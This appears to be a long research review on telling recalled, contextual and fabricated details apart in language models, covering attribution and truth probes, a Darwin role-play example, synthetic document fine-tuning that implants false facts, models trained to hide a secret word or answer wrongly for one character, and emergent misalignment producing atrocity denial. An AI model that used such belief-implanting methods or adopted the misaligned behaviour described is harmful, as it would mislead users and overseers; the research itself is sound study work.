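Brink and colleagues avoid contradictions by making sure that only one source can supply the answer. Their dataset, AttriWiki, covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and they built it separately for each model:

1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and found the names in each passage, leaving out any that resembled the page title. GPT-4o mini then picked up to three names per passage.
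2. They tested whether the model could produce each name without seeing it. They used a dialogue in which one speaker describes something and the other names it, a direct question, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success was enough for the name to count as known.
3. If the name was known, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage. If it was unknown, GPT-4o mini left it in and removed a different name, so that the editing wouldn't give away the label.
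4. GPT-4o mini added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", for the model to complete.

A known name then has to come from the weights and an unknown one from the text. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model without hand labelling.

A probe could do well just by detecting whether a name is familiar, because all the "weights" examples involve names the model knows and all the "text" examples involve names it doesn't. The passages also differ slightly in wording, and classifiers given only the text, without activations, reached a Macro-F1 (explained below) of 0.65 to 0.68. Some "known" names may also be good guesses, because the cut-off passage can contain enough clues to work out the missing name.

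Adding or removing text can itself change how a model answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained other text, even irrelevant text. So even if a model recalls a fact when asked directly, its answer in a long conversation may not come from that fact.

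A third approach is to have another model judge afterwards where each fact came from. *From Storage to Access* (2026) studies a system that adds facts to a set retrieved from a database. GPT-4o labelled an added fact as coming from the weights if it couldn't be derived from the retrieved set. Between 80% and 96% of the added facts got this label, depending on the model. But a made-up fact would get the same label as a recalled one, because it can't be derived from the retrieved set either.

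### What the AttriWiki probes detect

Brink and colleagues read activations at two points: the first token the model generates and the last token of the name. They trained three kinds of probe. The simplest is a linear probe on the final layer. The second learns how much weight α to give each layer ℓ, blends the layers and applies a linear probe to the result:

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ, with the weights α_ℓ adding up to 1

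The third probe also blends the layers but replaces the linear part with a small neural network.

They report Macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the two labels. The score for one label is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of examples the probe correctly gives that label, FP the number it wrongly gives the label, and FN the number it misses. With 100 examples of each source and four mistakes on each, both scores are 192/200, so the Macro-F1 is 0.96. These are the results on held-out passages:

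| Model | Token | Final layer | Blended layers, linear | Blended layers, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First generated | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | First generated | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | First generated | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last of the name | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | Last of the name | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Last of the name | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

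Blending layers helped considerably, while the neural network added little. The blended linear probes relied mostly on middle or slightly later layers. Scores were highest at the last token of the name, but the activation there also identifies the name, which makes familiarity easier to detect, so the first generated token is a safer place to probe.

The researchers then tested the blended linear probes, without retraining, on two existing question sets. Questions in SQuAD come with a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers removed questions the model could answer without the passage. Questions in WebQuestions come with no passage. The probes' accuracy was 0.92 to 0.996 on SQuAD and 0.96 to 0.996 on WebQuestions.

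These figures look better than they are. The correct label was always "text" for SQuAD and always "weights" for WebQuestions, so a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored 100% on both. Brink and colleagues ran three further tests to rule out shortcuts like this:

- **Irrelevant passage.** They paired questions the model could answer from its weights with random passages. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers "weights", so it doesn't merely detect a passage.
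- **Decoy.** They used passages that contained the correct answer word for word in an unrelated context. In the Llama model, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.72 and the neural network's to 0.54, close to guessing.
- **Both sources.** When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe labelled 87% of the answers "text".

Brink and colleagues take the last result as evidence that the probe doesn't just detect whether the model knows a fact. That seems right, but nobody knows which source the model used in those cases. A probe that partly responds to the presence of the answer in the prompt would give the same result, and the decoy test suggests that this probe does respond to it.

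The AttriWiki probes also worked on contradictory prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, although they were never trained on contradictions. Their Macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for probes built by the earlier method. They did worse than the earlier probes on some subjects. For Qwen, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.63 on facts about companies and products and the earlier one scored 0.76, probably because AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns or makes a product.

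None of these tests shows how the probe handles fabrication. WebQuestions comes closest, because its answers are labeled "weights" whether the model knew them or made them up.

### Wrong source, wrong answer

Brink and colleagues also tested whether models made more errors when they answered from the wrong source. They gave the models SQuAD questions that only one source could answer. Either the model knew the answer and the passage was random, or the model didn't know the answer and the passage contained it. They then compared the probe's label with the source the model should have used.

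When an answer required the model's own knowledge but the probe labelled it "text", errors were up to about 70% more common than when the label matched. When an answer required the passage but the probe labelled it "weights", errors were about 30% more common. These increases are relative, so if 20 of every 100 answers were wrong when the label matched, up to 34 would be wrong in the first case and 26 in the second.

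Using the wrong source is a plausible cause of the extra errors, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A confusing question could cause the model to answer wrongly and the probe to misidentify the source. Many answers from the right source were also wrong, so an attribution probe can't replace checking whether the answer is correct.

Some causal evidence suggests that models process knowledge from their weights differently from information in the text. According to Tighidet and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that adjusting particular attention heads changed which source a model used to answer questions about capital cities. Brink and colleagues cite later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that the two kinds of information pass through largely separate attention circuits.

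### Whether a model recognises its own words

A researcher or user may have written or edited some of the model's earlier replies in a conversation. A model that could distinguish its own words from inserted ones would have some information about where a detail came from.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several Claude models could tell their own answers from words inserted into the text. He showed each model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

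Lindsey next tested what this judgement depended on. He made a vector for "bread" by taking the model's activations when asked about bread and subtracting its average activations when asked about other things. He added this vector to the activations for the original sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to answer that the word was unintended, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding a vector for an unrelated word, or adding the "bread" vector after the reply, had no such effect. The model's judgement therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations as well as the text. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared only when he edited certain layers. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

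Models often fail to detect more natural insertions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. The model identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms.

A model can also react to its own words without being asked about them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

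H = −Σ p log p

A model's next-token entropy is 0 if it assigns all the probability to one token and about 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. Five chat models each read the answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. It persisted when all the models played a pirate or a scientist. When a Llama model played different characters, its entropy was lowest when it read a text as the character it had played while writing it.

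Explicit detection seems to work differently. In one test, the researchers asked the Llama model to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". The model reported that someone had inserted the opening. When they replaced the model's stored information about the request with that from a request to describe haggis, it stopped reporting the insertion. The part of this edit along the directions for entropy and surprise did not affect what the model reported.

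These findings affect how to test characters, because a model may process a detail it invented differently from one that a researcher invented and pasted into its reply. But recognising its own words doesn't help a model tell recall from fabrication, since it produced both.

### A conversation with Darwin

Suppose a prompt tells a model to play Charles Darwin at home in 1860 and mentions that a colleague, Edmund Harrow, is staying with him. In turn 1, the user asks where Darwin was born, and the character correctly answers Shrewsbury. In turn 2, the character introduces Harrow. In turn 3, the user asks who looks after Darwin's pigeons, and the model makes up an assistant called Samuel Pettle. In turn 9, the character mentions that Pettle has fed the birds.

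The readings below are predictions from the studies described so far, not results. The known-name features are the ones Ferrando and colleagues found, and the truth probe is a three-way probe with "neither" as one of its outputs.

| Detail | Origin | Attribution probe | Known-name features | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrewsbury, turn 1 | Recalled | Weights | Known | True |
| Harrow, turn 2 | Contextual, from the prompt | Text | Unknown | Neither |
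| Pettle, turn 3 | Fabricated | Probably weights | Unknown | Neither |
| Pettle, turn 9 | Contextual, from turn 3 | Text | Unknown | Neither, perhaps closer to true |

None of the attribution probe's labels is correct in turn 3. It will probably output "weights", because the name isn't in the text and all its training examples with missing names had that label. By turn 9, "text" is correct. The truth score might also rise by then, because the conversation contains a sentence that supports the claim, and Schouten and colleagues found that supporting premises raise truth scores.

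In turns 1 to 3, the attribution probe and the known-name features together could separate all three origins. "Weights" with a known name suggests the model recalled it, "text" with an unknown name suggests it came from the prompt, and "weights" with an unknown name suggests the model fabricated it. This would fail if the model made up a detail about a familiar person, such as putting Thomas Huxley, a real friend of Darwin's, in charge of the pigeons, because the readings would look like recall. A recalled name could also look fabricated if the person is obscure enough, as might happen with Joseph Parslow, Darwin's real butler.

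By turn 9, the readings for Pettle match those for Harrow, because the model can read both names in the text. A probe applied only at this point can't show that one name came from the prompt and the other was made up. Attribution therefore has to be recorded when a detail first appears. A researcher could do this in four steps:

1. List each specific detail the first time the character gives it.
2. Search the prompt and the user's messages for it. If it is there, label it contextual.
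3. If it isn't, ask for the same detail in several fresh conversations with different wording, and treat a stable answer as a sign of recall.
4. Link every later mention to the first one. To check that the later mention depends on it, delete the earlier mentions, regenerate the reply and see whether the detail disappears.

The third step can't catch a model that makes up the same likely answer, such as a common Victorian name, every time. Each detail also needs its own label, because details in the same sentence can have different origins. If the character adds in turn 9 that Pettle has a bad cough, the name is contextual and the cough is newly fabricated.

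These probes have not been validated on this kind of text. Brink and colleagues list dialogue among the settings that still need testing, and say that their probe works poorly when an answer contains no clear name.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

A made-up detail in a conversation can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one more false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models commit too strongly to an early mistake, which leads them to make others they otherwise wouldn't.

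*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures this effect in long answers by comparing the chance of an unsupported claim (U) after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one (S):

RR = P(U next | U now) / P(U next | S now)

An RR of 1 would mean that the previous claim makes no difference. RR rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Part of this effect could arise because some topics are unfamiliar throughout, so the study repeated the calculation using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In those answers, the effect was weaker but RR was still above 1, rising from 1.08 to 1.71. However, a model's knowledge may cover one part of a topic and not the next, which would also make unsupported claims cluster.

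So the Darwin character could give Pettle a cottage, a wife and a complaint about his wages. A count of unsupported statements would include these as three separate fabrications, but a record of first appearances would show that they all go back to turn 3.

### Existing labels for what characters say

No known study labels a character's statements by all these origins. Role-play researchers more often test whether a statement suits the character. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of the field, uses "character hallucination" for responses that don't fit the assigned role, such as Shakespeare knowing about the Second World War. By that definition, Shakespeare's knowledge of the war is a hallucination even though the model recalls it correctly. Pettle isn't one, because a Victorian naturalist could well have had an assistant.

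Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) deal more directly with the source of a model's answers in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*. They collected 72,000 interviews with more than 2,000 characters and used a confidence threshold to limit the influence of the model's stored knowledge on its replies. This improved factual precision by 18% on questions designed to mislead the character and reduced errors about time by 44%. Limiting stored knowledge is meant to keep characters from talking about things they shouldn't know, but a model playing Darwin also needs that knowledge to give his birthplace.

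*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares scenes in model-written autobiography with the documented record of the person's life. This comparison can identify claims that the record doesn't support, but it can't show whether the model made them up or learned them from an unreliable source.

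## Testing facts added by training

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model learned in training, so researchers studying recall and attribution have to infer it from page views or from the model's own answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a false fact into a model. They then know which fact the model learned and from which texts, and they can compare the modified model with the original.

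Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this approach to measure belief depth, meaning how far an added fact behaves like one from ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fell into four groups:

| Group | Example of an implanted falsehood |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
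| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A single sentence would leave too much unspecified, such as whether a year would still be the same length under the new law of gravity.

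### Three ways to add a fact

The simplest method is prompting, which puts the fact in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive prompts for a fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.

Direct editing changes the weights that link a subject to an answer. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit, which could, for example, change a model's answer for the ideal temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The method handles one short association at a time, so they split each description into single-sentence claims.

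The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had described earlier in 2025. It works as follows:

1. A language model plans many kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises them. All of them treat the false fact as true.
2. The researchers put the same marker at the start of each document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
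3. They train the chat model to predict this text, but leave the marker out of the training loss.

The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each model was trained on some 20 million tokens about its fact. Models typically began to answer as if the false fact were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in related reasoning.

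### Three tests of depth

To test whether a model uses a fact in reasoning only distantly related to it, Slocum and colleagues gave it practical tasks, questions about the fact's consequences, and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from several assumptions). Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better for the researchers, who excluded ambiguous responses. Prompting and SDF did well, while direct editing mostly failed. AlphaEdit stores an association using the activation at the subject's last token, which also contains information about the preceding words. With a long, complicated claim, the edit may therefore attach the answer to a particular phrasing instead of the subject.

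The researchers then challenged the models by warning them that "You were just finetuned on something false" and telling them to rely on common sense, by asking them to find errors in a text that supported the false fact, and by having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. One implanted falsehood was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, which they actually rejected. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model gave the real result. Results for the other facts were mostly similar, although SDF models gave up some of the egregious ones.

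For the third test, they trained a logistic regression probe at layer 35 on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and the other matching the real one. An implant succeeded only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. These are the results of all three tests, with a stricter probe test in the last row:

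| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant reasoning | Strong, but weaker for egregious facts | Weak | Strong, but weaker for egregious facts |
| Challenge | Often abandons the fact | Weak | Keeps most facts, but not all egregious ones |
| Standard truth probe | Usually reads the false fact as true, except egregious ones | Weak | Usually reads the false fact as true, except egregious ones |
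| Probe trained on implanted facts | Detects most of the falsehoods | Detects most of the falsehoods | Misses all the later events and three of the five earlier ones |

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in facts implanted by SDF either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

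Detailed evidence in the text had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the real facts, SDF models often accepted it. But an unmodified model was about as likely to accept search results that supported the falsehood, so this doesn't show that implanted facts are unusually weak.

The distant-reasoning test could overstate belief, because SDF makes a model more likely to mention the implanted subject even where it is barely relevant. One SDF model was trained on the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci ratios. When asked to estimate tuition revenue from certain finance degrees, it cited the invented research as a reason for demand. The judge could count such an answer as fitting the false fact even if the fact had no effect on the arithmetic. The marker and web pages greatly reduced these stray mentions without much effect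 on belief, so the mentions probably don't explain the whole result.

### From a training text to a truth score

In one version of the method, the researchers trained models on invented conversations instead of documents. In one conversation, an assistant tells someone planning a course for apprentice chefs that professionals bake cakes at 450°F. It gives reasons, such as a dark crust and fast, even rising, and recommends textbooks for further reading. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on documents when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation.

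Slocum and colleagues then asked an SDF model to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The question doesn't mention baking temperatures, so to use the implanted fact, the model has to infer that hotter ovens wear out sooner and therefore cost more to maintain.

Qwen3-32B was challenged more directly, with instructions to think critically and look for contradictions. Its reasoning included the fact that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. The model therefore still had access to the older information but favoured the implanted version.

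For the truth score, the researchers would compare a statement that cakes bake at 450°F with one that they bake at 350°F. Suppose their calibrated scores are 0.1 and 0.9 in the original model. After a successful implant, they might be 0.9 and 0.1. If both were 0.9, the implant would count as a failure because the new claim would have been added without replacing the old one.

### Why some facts stayed brittle

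The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well SDF would work, explaining close to 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own ratings of the facts' plausibility explained much less.

An egregious falsehood contradicts much of what a model learned in earlier training. That training included many physics problems that use the inverse square law, and many other facts, such as the orbits of planets, depend on it. Fine-tuning can add a conflicting answer without removing this earlier knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

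Training on more varied documents increased belief in egregious facts. For one of these facts, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones for the same number of training steps. These results fit the idea that new and old associations compete, but the researchers didn't trace that competition inside the model.

### Falsehoods that probes could still detect

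A standard probe might miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge because its training data contains no implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. For each of the 60 facts, they trained probes at layer 15 on statements about the other 59 and tested them on that fact. The implanted true facts make it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic training.

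These probes detected most of the falsehoods, including some that SDF had implanted. They missed the most plausible SDF falsehoods, which no single direction separated from true statements.

A probe that detects a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers examined one probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up traces of this style.

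### Truth scores and origin

The standard probe gave similar readings whether a false fact was in the prompt or in the weights, so a high truth score doesn't show which one a claim came from. Challenging the model directly distinguished the two cases better, because a model given the false fact in its prompt often went back to what it had learned in training.

A high score also does not mean that the training text was reliable. The researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document stating that the document was meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in egregious facts. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them, made little difference.

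The model did not come to believe the false facts when the training conversations included instructions to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed those instructions, the model no longer answered as if it believed them.

By this reference's definitions, an implanted falsehood is recalled content once the model repeats it from its weights. It resembles the associated error that Obama was born in Chicago. If someone trained a model on thousands of documents about Samuel Pettle, a made-up pigeon keeper for Darwin, claims about him would become recalled content too. A truth probe might then score those claims as true even though Pettle never existed.

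### Later results and criticism

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reused several of these tests on Qwen3-8B. They wanted one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt, without new training for each fact. They trained the model on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed in that field before the document, and then tested the model on new facts.

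A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often followed a fact in the prompt, but it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt. After training, the model often stated the same kind of fact without this attribution. Training can therefore change how a model reports its sources even when the actual source stays the same.

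For comparison, the researchers also trained 25 ordinary SDF models, one per fact. These resisted challenges better than the model that took its facts from the prompt. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the prompted model for following the fact and never citing the prompt. They acknowledge that this could have taught it to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply.

They also used a Jacobian lens, which converts activations from the middle layers into likely output words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In an SDF model, the readings were low for its own implanted falsehood and higher for other false facts. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' standard probe results, although the lens was designed for the original model and could miss signs of falsity that training had changed.

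Sutradhar and Roger also measured how much higher a probability a model assigned to "real" for 24 real things than for 24 fictional ones. Ordinary SDF reduced this gap, even for things unrelated to the implanted fact, while scores on standard ability tests stayed about the same. Adding one falsehood to a model may therefore make it worse at recognising invented names in general.

Implanted facts do not always carry over to behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the attitudes they expressed when asked directly, but not in practical tasks or on loosely related questions. This result limits how far the findings of Slocum and colleagues apply, but doesn't contradict them, because these subjects involve opinions as well as facts.

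*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that checking whether a model believes an implanted fact is about as hard as checking any other belief, because researchers have to use the same methods. The model might also be playing a role, or believe the fact only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of the earlier SDF experiments, also considers measurement the main problem. It describes models as having belief-like tendencies instead of definite beliefs.

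### Fictional events

Some researchers train models on texts about invented events, which keeps the new facts from competing with what the models already know. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o outline 100 such events and write about each one in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. GPT-4o then wrote questions about the documents and tried to answer them without seeing the text. For their tests, the researchers kept only the questions it couldn't answer this way.

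The researchers trained several Llama and Gemma models on 5% fiction and 95% web text. They tested verbatim memorisation by giving a model the start of a document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models almost never did this before training, or for documents left out of training, so an exact match would show that the model had memorised the text. They tested memorisation of facts with multiple-choice questions.

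Models quickly memorised structured lists of people, places and other details, but this improved their answers less than training on varied documents did. Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events left out of training as on questions about events included in it, so some of the improvement must have come from something other than learning specific facts, such as the style of the stories or overlap between them.

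Other collections test models on facts that appear only in the prompt. *NeoQA* (2025) pairs invented news events with questions that require combining details from several sentences. A model can't have learned these events in training, so it can answer correctly only by using the text or guessing.

Fictional events could also provide better labels for attribution probes. A researcher could train a model on documents about many invented people, leave two details about each person out of the training data, and supply only one of them in the prompt. Questions about the same person could then produce recalled, contextual and fabricated answers, so a probe couldn't tell the three kinds of answer apart just by recognising familiar names. The researcher would still need to ask the model about people left out of training, because the FictionalQA results show that a model can guess some invented details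 without having read them.

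## Testing whether the model represents a character's claims as true

Training on synthetic documents can make a model treat a false claim as true. A model playing a character also makes false claims, but it might still represent them as false. Researchers have used truth probes to test this, first on models trained to answer wrongly for one named character and later on models playing historical figures.

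### Models that answer wrongly for one character

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake if it contained the name Bob. On sums, Bob accepts only the correct answer with its first digit raised by one, so he calls 23 + 45 = 68 false and 23 + 45 = 78 true. The researchers wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions with rules like this one. They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models.

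They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. For Bob, the two differ, and the test shows which one the probe learned. The researchers measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the correct ones a probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

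The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method's average AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and it recovered 75% of the gap.

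The layer made a large difference. Probes trained on Alice's prompts worked best on Bob's in the middle layers, while in later layers they sometimes predicted Bob's wrong answer. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.86 at the final layer, almost the same as for Alice, so the correct answer was still present there. But a researcher who doesn't know when the model is wrong can't train that probe. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe's performance on Alice's questions is close to its best.

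Label-free methods can train on Bob's prompts too, but training CCS on all the prompts reduced the share of the gap it recovered on Bob's hard questions from 54% to 15%. Varied prompt wording also hurt performance. In the Mistral model, it reduced the average across all methods from 63% to 41%.

The experiment shows that a model can give a character's wrong answer and still represent the right one. Bob is a very simple character, though. His mistakes follow one rule, and the model learned them in a short fine-tuning run that changed its weights only slightly. Later studies also test models that hide what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word from both its answers and its activations. Neither experiment tests what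 happens when a character has a whole set of beliefs that differ from the model's.

### Claims that are false now but were once believed

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 15 historical characters. Ten are real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a radio engineer from the 1930s. Historical characters have an advantage over invented ones because researchers know roughly what they believed and can choose facts that a modern model certainly knows. The researchers sorted claims by whether they are true today and whether the character would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

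| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift across the Earth. |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false claim in the top row. If playing Darwin only makes a model's truth scores less reliable, the scores for both kinds should change by about the same amount. If the model represents Darwin's beliefs as true, the score for the aether claim should move towards true and the score for the claim about the Sun should not. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 claims of each kind, half about the character's own field and half about general knowledge of the time.

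Sturgeon and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the most important ones on Qwen 3 8B. They trained logistic regression probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They placed each claim in a user's message and read the activation at its last token, so the probe measures how the model represents a claim it has been given, rather than one it is making as Darwin. They report that the results barely changed when they put the claims in the model's own reply.

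They gave the models characters in four ways:

- **Prompting.** A system prompt describes the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- **In-context examples.** The prompt contains up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
- **Character training.** The researchers write a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model answers questions in line with it, and the model under study learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. It then trains on descriptions of itself written as the character. This method is called Open Character Training.

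Before testing whether the models represented a character's claims as true, the researchers checked that the models had adopted the character, using questions such as where the character was born. Llama answered as the character 100% of the time after prompting and 98% after fine-tuning, but only 50% of the time with 32 in-context examples. The 50% average combines famous characters, whom the model identified 80% to 100% of the time, with obscure ones it never identified. Weak results with in-context examples could therefore mean that the model failed to identify the character.

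### Emergent misalignment

The fifth intervention involves *emergent misalignment* rather than a historical character. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task unexpectedly starts to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the harmful behaviour must appear on prompts outside the training subject, its content must also lie outside that subject, and it must not be a side effect of the model becoming less capable.

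In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code written in response to coding requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces this finding and reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

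Studies disagree on how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it in few models from four other families. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two from Qwen. The studies used different test questions, which could explain some of the disagreement.

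Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on bad medical advice. The training raised the share of misaligned answers to open-ended, non-medical questions from zero to 6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. To measure changes in belief, they used 200 pairs of true and false claims on each of 13 subjects, including denial of historical atrocities, praise for the perpetrators, conspiracy theories and, as controls, ordinary facts.

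### How far the claims moved

The researchers compared the methods using calibrated lift and two behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. In both tests, they inserted a false claim into the model's reply. They then either asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." or asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the claim and whether its later reasoning was consistent with it. These are the results for Llama:

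| Training | Reported lift | Defended when challenged | Reasoned consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts followed the same order in Qwen, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but hardly affects what it represents as true, that emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world, and that character training falls in between.

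A dialogue with the fine-tuned Darwin illustrates the first part of this conclusion. Darwin says that the aether fills all of space and carries light. When the user questions this, he replies that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The model drops the claim but goes on speaking as Darwin.

The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the claims that are true today and that their characters also accepted, but a much smaller share of the characters' false beliefs. This difference suggests that the model's modern knowledge influenced when it backed down, since Darwin would have had no reason to treat his true and false beliefs so differently. The instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, so backing down could be good acting. But modesty should affect both sets of claims about equally, because half of each set concerns the character's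 own field.

The figures for emergent misalignment are harder to compare, because they come from different sets of claims. The lift of +0.28 is the average for the two subjects with the largest lifts, atrocity denial (+0.29) and praise for those responsible (+0.27), while the behavioural rates cover all 13 subjects, including the controls. The average lift over all 13 is about +0.11, close to the figure for character training.

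The controls also show that a model can defend a claim without representing it as any truer. The misaligned models often defended false claims about ordinary facts, even though the truth scores of such claims rose by only 0.01 in Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this as a general rigidity. The Llama model defended false claims more often than true ones (56% against 35%), so a refusal to back down can't fully explain the behaviour. But the 56% can't be used to measure how far the model believed atrocity denial.

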